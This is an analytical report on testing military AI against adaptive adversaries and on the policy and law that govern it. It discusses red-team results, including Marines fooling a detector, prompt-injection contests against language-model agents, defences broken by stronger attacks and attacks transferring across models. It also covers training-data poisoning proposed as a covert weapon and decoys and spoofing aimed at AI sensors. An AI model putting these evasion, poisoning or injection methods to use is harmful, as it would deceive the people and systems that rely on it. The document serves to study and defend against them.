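The story shows that this detector could miss people in plain view, and that a squad needed only a day and some rubbish to find out how. Root's account is credible because the failure reflected badly on his own agency. But the story does not give a failure rate. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent trials, all on one day against one prototype. Scharre said that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. People also repeat the story because it is funny, and a test in which the detector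 caught everyone would probably not have appeared in a book, so judging detectors by such stories would make them seem worse than they are.

The Marines' choice of tricks is more informative than the score. They tried things that soldiers would try, while someone with a background in machine learning might have spent the day computing a pattern to print on a jacket. The Marines' approach fits RAND's finding that simple methods can do more damage than sophisticated ones. A red team made up only of engineers will miss some of these simple tricks, but soldiers alone would be unlikely to find the patterns that the Dutch team computed.

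### Estimating what nobody found

Red teams report the weaknesses they found, but a commander also needs some idea of how many they missed. A second team can help. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is already marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works in principle for weaknesses, using the share of the second team's findings that the first team had already found.

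Suppose that one team finds 20 weaknesses in a system and another, working separately, finds 15. Five are on both lists, so the teams have found 30 between them. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of everything there is to find, then its 15 weaknesses are a quarter of the total:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

That would leave 30 that neither team found. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With four weaknesses in common, the total would be 75, and with six it would be 50.

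A bigger problem is that the method treats all weaknesses as equally easy to find. Suppose the system has 100 weaknesses, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. The first team finds 16 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 12 easy ones and 3 hard ones, so their totals are 20 and 15, as before. If the teams search independently, they will on average have 4.8 easy weaknesses in common (40 × 16/40 × 12/40) and 0.2 hard ones (60 × 4/60 × 3/60), which again makes 5. The formula therefore gives 60 instead of 100. About 70 weaknesses remain, rather than the 30 the formula implies, and about 53 of those are hard to find. The overlap consists mostly of easy weaknesses, so it makes the search look more thorough than it was.

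Weaknesses in language models seem to vary in this way, since some of the most general attacks in the contest with 464 participants each came from a single person. If two teams trained at the same places and read the same papers, their findings will also overlap more than chance would predict, which lowers the estimate further. But if the teams agree beforehand to look in different places, they will find few of the same weaknesses and the formula will give too high a total.

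It is unclear what counts as a single weakness in a trained network. The ring attack on KataGo could be one weakness or many thousands, depending on whether each variant counts separately. Retraining can also remove some weaknesses and create others, so the total may change between one team's tests and the next team's. The figure of 60 is therefore most useful as a warning that probably at least as many weaknesses remain as the teams have found. Small overlap between two teams' findings is much better evidence that many weaknesses remain than large overlap is that few do.

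### The enemy as a national programme

The two public contests offered prizes of $171,800 and $40,000. A state can spend far more, and can attack the data and the sensors as well as the finished model. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, 2025) describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, treats an opponent's AI as a target in itself. In May 2025, the newspaper PLA Daily advised attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

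Attacks on data include feeding in junk and corrupted examples, and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's appearance, radar signature, heat and engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points or trigger fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to filling the airwaves with noise, so that the opponent wastes limited computing capacity processing it. A red team that probes a model in a laboratory covers only some of these attacks and may miss how they combine. For example, a system that detects decoys by comparing camera and radar data may fail when noise jams the radar.

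Singer and Graham also describe a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and false signs of troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook them for real, and Blue opened fire, which gave away the positions of its own guns. Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. An exercise between two Chinese forces is weak evidence of how American systems would have coped. But it illustrates how a false alarm can lead to the loss of the battery that fires at the decoy. A test of the detector alone would record only the false alarm.

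Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against cameras, radar and heat sensors. JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals. RealAI's RealSafe automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model. The company sells it as a defensive tool, but an attacker could use it just as well to find a model's failures. Advertisements do not show that any of these products work, but they give red teams an inexpensive place to start, since a team can buy or copy the products. Singer and Graham want American units to train against opponents with deception kits, and want real and fake targets in every major exercise. Such training would still lack any equipment that the PLA keeps secret.

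*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and finds that it is seeking AI for every domain of warfare. China wants these systems for its own use, but an army that builds its own target detectors and decision-support systems also gets realistic models to practise against. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* warns that when military systems rely on public data, armed forces could be tempted to flood social media with false signals or disrupt companies that sell satellite images. No red team could rehearse that at full scale without deceiving the public too, so it has to use a simulated internet, which may not behave like the real one.

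Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the data rivals use to train their military AI, starting in peacetime. American law on covert action would require a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti thinks an engineer secretly working against a rival's programme from inside would have the best chance of success, but that this would also be the hardest and riskiest method.

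Conti expects poisoned data to make misidentification more likely, not certain, and acknowledges that China and Russia are developing defences. Rivals could also poison American data, and if a corrupted system harmed civilians, its owner might blame Washington. The article gives Conti's personal views and is not evidence that any such operation exists, but it does suggest the kind of attack that a competent planner on the other side might also propose.

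Attacks of this sort are hard for red teams to test for because a team usually receives a finished system. By then, an enemy may already have poisoned the public datasets or open-source models that, as INSS points out, developers routinely reuse. A team can start earlier by acting as the poisoner, or as a disloyal engineer, and trying to slip bad data past the developer's checks. The developer learns that the checks are weak if the team succeeds, and gets some evidence that they are strong if it fails. Even after a failed attempt, the developer does not know whether someone else has already got bad data through.

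### Is full access enough?

It would matter less that red teams lack all this if their access made them stronger than any real enemy, because a failed attack would then be very reassuring. Some evidence supports this argument. RAND, which doubted that attacks designed to hide objects from AI were feasible in the field, described digital attacks with complete knowledge of the model as a best case for the attacker. In the contest that tested only attacks through outside data, participants could read the conversation that led up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attack in a single exchange. Red teams can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one, since an enemy outside a classified network would know much less and might never find out whether an attack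 had worked.

But the inventors of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had full access too. They knew their own designs better than anyone and could test them as often as they liked, yet they mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They had not made a determined attempt to break what they had built. An upper bound from a contest likewise holds only for attackers no better than the contestants, and the DeepMind agents soon got through where people had almost stopped succeeding.

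The advantage of access also looks smaller when researchers measure it. When Nasr and colleagues attacked one of the defences, their software succeeded in 95 percent of cases with the published design and 76 percent without it. In the DeepMind experiments, a weaker attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios at first, and 8 once it could read Argon's reasoning. The strongest attacker broke 13 without seeing that reasoning. These are single comparisons on small sets of scenarios, but in both cases secrecy protected the system much less than the full-access argument requires.

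A real enemy may also gain access to the system by capturing a drone, recruiting an engineer, or downloading the public model that an army has adapted. An enemy that can't do so can practise on another model. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where between 44 and 81 percent of them worked. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so an enemy without access would do well to practise on the strongest model on public sale.

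The argument is most convincing for attacks that depend on the internal details of one model. Suppose a skilled team with full access and plenty of computing power spends six months looking for a printable pattern that hides a truck from a particular detector, and finds nothing. An enemy with similar skill and computing power but less knowledge will probably fail too, until the developer changes the detector or someone invents a better search. Full access would not help the team predict which coatings the enemy has in storage, which town it will fight over, or what someone added to the training data three years ago, because none of that information is in the system.

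## What do national rules and the law of war require before a system is fielded?

After the testers and the red team have reported, officials decide whether to field the system. Their government's rules specify what evidence they must demand, and the law of war limits what they may approve. The American rules explicitly mention an enemy who adapts. In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

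### Two versions of Directive 3000.09

That policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive sets standards for testing and identifies the weapons that need extra approval. It does not ban any kind of weapon, though Lawfare notes that many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does.

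The 2012 text required testing, training and doctrine together to "ensure" that these weapons would function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is weaker in two places. It requires the same measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will function as anticipated against adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

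Taken literally, "ensure" required anyone who wanted to field a weapon to show that it would work whatever the enemy tried, which no test record can show. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing and the National Academies committee both accept that testers cannot try everything. Officials therefore had to either reject every weapon or treat the word as a goal, and an outsider could not tell from an approval how strictly they had read it.

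Tests can supply "sufficient confidence", but the directive gives no figure for it. It leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A hurried official could accept a clean record on 3,000 ordinary photographs as sufficient, although that record has no bearing on images an enemy chooses.

The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits which enemy countermeasures count. Testers can't measure worst-case failure until someone specifies which alterations the enemy is allowed, and the phrase is a rough attempt to do so. Some limit is sensible, since it would be foolish to reject a detector because a patch the size of a football field defeats it in a simulation.

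But the new wording also moves the burden of proof. Any countermeasure that worked counted against the weapon under the 2012 text, whereas under the 2023 text a sceptic inside the Pentagon must first persuade colleagues that an enemy could realistically use it. Putting tyres on a bomber's wings is clearly practicable, but a reviewer who had never thought of it would not have raised it. The directive does not settle whether a countermeasure counts only if reviewers could have foreseen it.

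The 2023 directive also softens the standard only in part. Its section on testing requirements keeps the old purpose, "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and does not mention practicable countermeasures. A lawyer could argue for either standard, but officials will probably apply the softer one because it is the only one they can meet.

Other changes in 2023 made the directive stricter. Developers must design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Before fielding, they must show that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must monitor its data inputs for changes. These requirements protect against an adaptive attacker better than any promise based on tests before fielding. They also address Schuyler Moore's complaint about how long it takes to retrain a model.

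If the department modifies an approved weapon and the countermeasures it expects have changed substantially, the weapon needs a new senior review. As worded, this rule applies to modified weapons, so if only the enemy has changed, the directive requires monitoring and perhaps more tests, but does not clearly require a new approval. Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive's added design constraints and review requirements, but criticised changes to the definitions.

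### Who has to pass the senior review

The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Many weapons are exempt from this review. A drone like the Hornet, whose operator picks the target, would count as semi-autonomous and be exempt, though its makers would still have to test it. A system that defends a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision would also skip the review. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system. That appears to leave out decision-support systems such as Maven and Agent Network, even when they propose the targets.

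In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no programme had met the criteria or some had received waivers. After the 2023 revision, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the process. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review of a weapon to be waived. The 2023 clause no longer contains that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

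The directive is also stricter about some errors than others. Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, but when it calls for minimising failures, it means reducing unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This covers a detector that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. A detector that overlooks a patched aeroplane endangers the force that relies on it but usually doesn't cause a mistaken attack, so it falls only under the general requirement that weapons function as anticipated.

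### What the test manual adds

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, in effect since December 2024, turns these general standards into procedures for operational testing. It separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers to check that both sides measure the model the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves, and it may not contain any examples from the other three.

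The independent set has to use "pre-existing scenarios", such as the defense planning scenarios, the official descriptions of possible wars that the Pentagon uses to plan its forces. This prevents a developer from choosing a war that suits its system, but it also limits the test to what planners had imagined when they wrote the scenario. A scenario from 2022 is unlikely to have included the tyres that appeared on Russian bombers the following year. Testers should enlarge the set over time, so they can add the tyres now that they are known.

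The set must also allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs" and contain examples unlike the training data. Those requirements address chance errors and distribution shift. Deliberate deception falls under live-fire testing, which traditionally meant shooting at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. For AI systems, this testing must now include counter-AI techniques, and the manual lists data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Evasion means deceiving the system with manipulated inputs, as the Dutch patches did. Security researchers use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or its training data by querying the model, but the manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information from data with AI, which describes ordinary use. Two test teams could therefore read the same requirement and run quite different tests.

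Requiring attacks is an improvement on using a test set of difficult photographs. Testers also get good access, because the programme manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications. But the manual sets no minimum for the attackers' skill, time or computing power, and no score that the system must reach. A team could run a fixed collection of published attacks and report that it had complied, though Nasr and colleagues showed that results from such a test can mean very little.

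The manual's biggest gap is that it does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error as KataGo did. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as image detectors do. The test office intended to add the other two when it had mature procedures for them. Waiting was probably right, because a procedure that testers do not trust would make a system seem more reliable than it had been shown to be.

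The exclusion does not stop anyone from fielding such systems. General rules on testing still apply to them, but the specific requirements for independent data and counter-AI attacks do not. An image detector that flags trucks therefore faces stricter written test requirements than Agent Network. The manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, the invented statements typical of the language models it excludes.

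### The 2026 order

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected an update that could radically change the American approach to AI in war. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine.

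Not everyone agreed that the wording needed replacing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update and called the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for national security staff to have the most advanced commercial models "without delay". It also requires the AI they adopt to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Good scores under the conditions the designers planned for are therefore not enough. But the definition does not mention an opponent, so a supplier could offer results from tests with fog, snow and dirty lenses as evidence of robustness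 without having tested the system against any attack.

Read literally, another clause would be stricter than the 2012 directive. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Russia can degrade a GPS receiver with a jammer, and perhaps a detector with paint, and no contract will prevent either. The context suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of suppliers who might switch off or alter their own products, which a contract can help prevent.

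The order could still improve testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for a plan that should include a special test range. Joint red-team exercises with private companies may also follow. But the range depends on funding from Congress, and the White House reviews the test methods before any publication. Outsiders can therefore see the pressure to speed up AI adoption more easily than the standards meant to accompany it.

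A draft Senate defence bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons function "against adaptive adversaries", which is the 2012 wording without the limit to practicable countermeasures. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's had not gone beyond committee.

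### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote Manual 5000.101, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides on exceptions to the manual for systems it oversees. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He considered many of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

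The staff cuts at DOT&E weaken the independent check on testing, though they need not reduce the number of tests, because the armed services' own test organisations do most of the practical work. A service that wants a weapon soon has a reason to accept an easy set of attacks, and DOT&E is supposed to notice if it does. Judging whether a red team tried hard enough takes more expertise than checking that one took part, so the counter-AI requirement is one of the rules most likely to suffer from the cuts. If the Senate's draft also became law, the smaller office would have a duty that even the larger one could not have fulfilled as written.

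### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI directive, *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all AI in the ministry, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. The American directive covers only weapons, so it seems not to apply to Maven, but JSP 936 would apply to a British equivalent. JSP 936 also requires parts of the ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, so that named people are answerable, and it requires more scrutiny for riskier systems.

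The directive puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The one closest to Directive 3000.09 requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Whoever wants to field a system must therefore prove that it meets this standard, much as under the American rules, and neither country sets a numerical threshold. The principle also requires fresh checks when the ministry deploys a system in a new context. It does not describe an enemy who adapts, so the American text is more explicit about that problem, even after the 2023 changes.

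Another strength of British practice is its long use of safety cases, which are assurance cases for the claim that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer must state that environment, so a reviewer can check whether it includes an enemy and object if it covers only roads and weather. The reviewer still has to think of checking, but an omission is easier to spot in a written argument than in a test score.

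### Legal weapons reviews

Treaty law is harder to change than national policy, which a minister can revise. Most states have accepted Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the Protocol, while the United States signed but never ratified it and reviews its weapons under its own directives.

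A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For an AI system, the hardest part is usually Article 51, which prohibits attacks with weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Whether a system can be directed this way depends on its performance, so the reviewer needs test results, and if those are unreliable, the legal opinion will be too. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the things to examine.

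The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol bases the review on the weapon's normal use, as the state expects it at the time. States don't have to foresee every possible misuse. If they did, no weapon would pass, since a soldier can aim a rifle at a child. The commentary does not settle whether normal use includes use against an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon.

There is a reasonable argument that a legal review need not consider enemy deception, because an enemy's tricks are not part of the weapon's intended use. Armies have long been able to fool radar with strips of foil, yet nobody concludes that radar-guided missiles are unlawful. If the possibility of deception counted against a weapon, reviewers would have to reject every weapon with a sensor.

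The opposing case is that normal use of a weapon in war means use against people trying to avoid being hit, so it includes use against enemy deception. The Protocol itself names camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses, and a state that has accepted it can hardly claim to be surprised when an enemy uses them. On this view, deception also shouldn't be compared to misuse, because a weapon's owner can forbid misuse but can't forbid an enemy to camouflage its trucks.

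The second argument seems stronger, but it doesn't make every weapon that an enemy can fool unlawful. A reviewer can ask what the weapon does when expected deception succeeds. If a patch makes a drone overlook a tank and fly home, no civilian is in danger. If ordinary camouflage netting makes it attack farm vehicles, the army may be unable to direct it at military objectives in the conditions it expects to meet. A developer can often change what the weapon does when fooled without making its detector harder to fool, for example by having the drone hold fire when its sensors give conflicting readings.

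It is hard to judge how much an Article 36 review adds in practice, because the Protocol prescribes no procedure or outside check and states do not have to publish the results. The duty to review covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is any of these. The ICRC guide calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon it has already reviewed. If developers retrain a detector every few weeks, someone has to decide which updates are large enough to require a new review.

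### Ruses and perfidy

Most of the deception discussed here is lawful. Article 37 permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly, provided that they break no other rule of the law of war and do not abuse its protections. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Striped trucks, tyres and Gerbera drones clearly count as ruses, as does the planted news story about the air-defence battery.

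Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect others, with intent to betray that belief. Standard examples are pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. The rule is meant to protect people who really are surrendering, since soldiers who have been ambushed from behind a white flag will hesitate to respect the next one. Article 38 separately bans improper use of the red cross emblem whether or not anyone is hurt, so a crew that painted a red cross on an ammunition truck would break the law even if no drone came near it.

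AI adds a case that the drafters did not have to consider. Suppose an army covers a truck full of soldiers in a computed pattern that makes an enemy drone's detector label it an ambulance. The truck carries no emblem, and a person would see only coloured blotches on it. The drone does not attack, and the soldiers drive up to an enemy post and kill the people in it.

One can argue that this is only camouflage. The article concerns betraying an adversary's confidence, but a detector cannot trust anything, and no person on the other side believed anything about the truck. Courts also tend to read criminal prohibitions narrowly, and every example in the article is something a person would recognise.

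But the detector ignored the truck because its owners had programmed it to spare ambulances, as the law requires. The pattern exploits that instruction just as a painted red cross exploits a soldier's orders to do the same. If the trick were lawful and became common, the obvious defence would be to remove the ambulance category from the software, which would endanger real ambulances. The ban on perfidy exists to prevent that harm, so it should probably be read to cover the pattern, though no court has decided such a case.

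Some deceptions instead take protection away from others. In the Army Cyber Institute researchers' example of the red stars, removing the stars from the tanks when war begins would be a ruse. Painting them on a civilian's van is not perfidy, because it invites an attack rather than a promise of safety. It is still unlawful, because Article 57 requires everyone conducting military operations to take constant care to spare civilians.

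### When a deceived system hits civilians

Suppose enemy deception causes a drone's software to misidentify a bus as a missile launcher, and the drone destroys the bus. The deception does not cancel the legal duties that several people had before the strike.

Those who planned or decided on the attack had to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military. They also had to choose weapons and methods to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Whoever controlled the drone had to call off the attack if it became apparent that the vehicle was a bus. Article 50 requires them to assume a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes. Neither these rules nor the others set a percentage, so a detector's 90 percent confidence score does not settle whether doubt remains.

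What is feasible depends on what people know and have at hand. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This protects a commander fooled by a wholly new trick, but it gives much less protection to one who knew about the trick and had a second sensor available but did not use it. A red team's report can therefore increase a commander's legal duties, because a known weakness calls for more checking. This can give an army an incentive to keep its commanders uninformed. Directive 3000.09 counters this incentive by requiring training that explains a weapon's limits, including those that result from enemy action.

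The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade suggests how a court might approach this. NATO aircraft hit the embassy that May, killing three people, because American intelligence had wrongly placed a Yugoslav military supply office at that address. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for Yugoslavia found that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for relying on wrong information from another agency. A commander who relies on a deceived decision-support system could make a similar argument.

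The same committee thought that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they were inadequate. This average-case reasoning suits accidents like the wrong address, but it works poorly for deception, because an enemy who has found one way to make a detector attack buses can use it again tomorrow. A thousand correct strikes last month are then no evidence that the precautions are adequate. After the first strike on a bus, a commander who has learned the cause can no longer claim to be surprised by another.

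Criminal guilt is narrower than state responsibility. The war crime of directing an attack against civilians requires intent, and a commander who honestly believed that the bus was a launcher did not intend to attack civilians. The state may still have broken its obligations if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, and it can owe compensation even if no one is convicted.

Article 58 also requires the enemy to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible, including by keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas. An inflatable launcher endangers nobody in an empty field, but it can draw a missile strike onto residents if it is placed beside a block of flats. The party that put it there can't escape blame on the grounds that the launcher was fake.

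In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?*, Jonathan Kwik (2024) proposes that when a countermeasure against AI leads to foreseeable harm, the duties of an attacker should pass to whoever designed the countermeasure. A soldier who wears patterned glasses so that a drone will overlook him is only hiding, but someone who designs a pattern to send the drone into a bus has in effect chosen the target and should have to take an attacker's precautions.

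The proposal would close a gap, because otherwise the side whose deception picked the victims could say that it never fired a shot. But the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and painting a pattern is not obviously one. It is also hard to judge what harm was foreseeable when the side that made the pattern cannot examine the enemy's software. A pattern meant only to hide a truck may make an unknown detector target the car behind it. An army with a carelessly made weapon might also blame its enemy for every mistake. However, holding the deceiver responsible need not excuse the weapon's user. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, so both could be at fault for the same strike on a bus.

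### Is it lawful to poison an enemy's data?

During a war, whether it is lawful to poison an enemy's training data depends mainly on what the poisoned model will do. Corrupting the data so that a detector overlooks tanks is a ruse, and hard to distinguish legally from camouflage. Corrupting it so that the detector mistakes school buses for launchers foreseeably kills civilians. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if those conducting it can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. By that test, the second kind of poisoning could be an attack on civilians, even though the weapons used would belong to the military whose data was corrupted.

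The effects of poisoning training data are harder to direct than those of paint, and even Major Conti, who advocates poisoning, expects it only to make misidentification more likely. A state that cannot predict whether poisoning will protect its tanks or endanger civilian buses would struggle to show that it took constant care to spare civilians. If it poisons a public dataset, the corrupted examples may also reach hospitals or carmakers that use the same data. An operation confined to one military programme is easier to defend legally.

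Timing is another problem, because if poisoning is mainly a pre-conflict activity, as Samuel White argues, most of it will happen when the rules on ruses, perfidy and attacks usually do not yet apply. In peacetime, the main limits are the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs and, for states that accept it as a separate rule, respect for sovereignty. Britain has said that it does not recognise such a rule for cyber operations. A state that fills its own websites with misleading photographs probably violates neither rule, but one that breaks into a rival's servers to alter labels might. If the corrupted detector leads to a strike on a bus three years later, after war has broken out, investigators would first have to discover that someone had tampered with the data, and lawyers would then have to decide whether the law of war applies to an act committed in peacetime.

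## What is a state's certificate worth to a rival state?

National test rules and legal reviews exist to inform the government that fields a system. A rival with border posts within range also wants to know how the system will behave, and it has to decide how much to trust what that government says.

Suppose state A patrols a disputed border with armed drones that find and attack military vehicles on their own. A assures its neighbour, state B, that the drones will never strike beyond a certain line on A's side. A's engineers can show, and may even be able to prove, that the software will not release a weapon when the drone's computed position puts the target beyond the line. But B cares about the drone's actual position, and the computed position comes from satellite signals, which others can counterfeit. If A also promises to attack only military vehicles, that promise depends on what the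 camera records, and others can stage that too. A's assurance therefore depends on the unstated condition that nobody feeds the drones false inputs that A's defences miss.

It can even be unclear which equipment A is vouching for. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that captures a target, the node that validates it and the weapon that attacks it may change with the circumstances. A could certify every drone it owns but leave out a border radar that directed one of them to a target.

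### When B deceives the drones

In a crisis, B moves a supply column near the border and spoofs satellite signals to protect it. One of A's drones computes that it is several kilometres west of its true position, crosses the border and destroys a truck. A's promise has failed because of B's own spoofing.

B has some control here, because it can rely on A's assurance for as long as it leaves the drones alone. That is little use to a state that may have to fight A. Misleading A's drones is part of B's defence, and B would have to give that up to keep the assurance, which lapses when B switches on its jammers. B's leaders may also not know whether their own units are jamming drones, since a battalion commander who sees one overhead will use whatever jammer is available. And B will want to find out in peacetime which signals mislead the drones. The most direct way is to try some on a patrol,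 which A could easily mistake for preparation for an attack.

A also worries that B could deliberately lure one of its drones across the line, then show the world a burnt-out truck as evidence that A broke its promise.

### When a third state deceives them

State C would gain from a war between A and B. Its agents set up a transmitter near the border, and one of A's drones hits one of B's guard posts and kills six soldiers. B collects fragments with A's serial numbers on them. A's records show that the drone never left A's side of the border, and both governments are telling the truth as far as they know it.

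In this case, neither B's restraint nor A's good faith can ensure that the assurance holds. The certificate's value to B depends on how skilled C is and how badly C wants a war, and A's test results contain no information about either. C may not even need to interfere with the drones. If A's officers choose targets using a decision-support system that processes news reports, C can plant a false report that B is massing troops at the guard post.

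A and B both want the drones to be hard for C to misdirect, but B would want them to be easy to fool in a war with A. A system that resists everyone's deception except B's would suit B best, but A will not build one.

### How far a pass should move B

Suppose B starts out undecided. It gives a 50 percent chance that A's system is robust, meaning that it keeps to its limits under any deception an enemy could realistically attempt, and a 50 percent chance that it is fragile. A reports that the system passed a benign test. For illustration, say that robust systems pass such a test 99 percent of the time and fragile ones 95 percent. By Bayes's rule, B should now believe that the system is robust with probability

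(0.50 × 0.99) / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The pass has raised B's confidence that A's system is robust from 50 to 51 percent. This can happen even if A didn't cheat or cut corners, because fragile systems fail mostly when somebody deceives them, and nobody tries to deceive them in a benign test.

Now suppose that A and B agree on an adversarial test, with attackers and a budget that both accept, and that only 40 percent of fragile systems pass it. If robust systems still pass 99 percent of the time, then after a pass B would put the probability that A's system is robust at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.40), or about 71 percent. A would need about 22 benign passes in a row to persuade B as much, assuming each test provides new evidence, which repeating the same test does not.

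That still leaves nearly a 30 percent chance that the drones along B's border are fragile. The result also depends on B starting out undecided, and rivals are usually more suspicious than that. If B had begun only 20 percent confident that the drones were robust, the same pass would have raised its confidence to just 38 percent.

A pass is much weaker evidence if B can't see every test. Suppose A runs three independent adversarial tests in private and publishes one that it passed. A fragile system has a 78 percent chance of passing at least one of the three (1 − 0.6³), so if B suspects that A works this way, its belief that the system is robust should rise only to 56 percent. A failure that B saw would change its belief far more than a pass, lowering it to below 2 percent. A state with doubts about its own system therefore has good reason to avoid shared tests.

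### Results that double as instructions

To judge whether the adversarial test deserved the 40 percent figure, B would want the full report: which attacks the testers tried, how long each took, which succeeded, and what A changed afterwards. B could use any successful attack in that report at the start of a war. The failed attacks would also help B by showing where not to look. A could repair each flaw before disclosing it, but the disclosure could still help B find a related flaw that A had not repaired. In the Go program KataGo, close variants of the original attack still worked after repairs.

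Missile treaties largely avoided this difficulty. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia told each other how many missiles and warheads they had deployed. Those numbers don't help anyone shoot down a missile, but a state that learns which pattern hides a truck from a drone can use it to hide its own trucks.

Putting B's experts on the test team creates a conflict of interest. An expert who finds a serious flaw can report it to A, which will fix it, or hide it from A and tell B's army. A therefore can't rely on a clean report from such a team.

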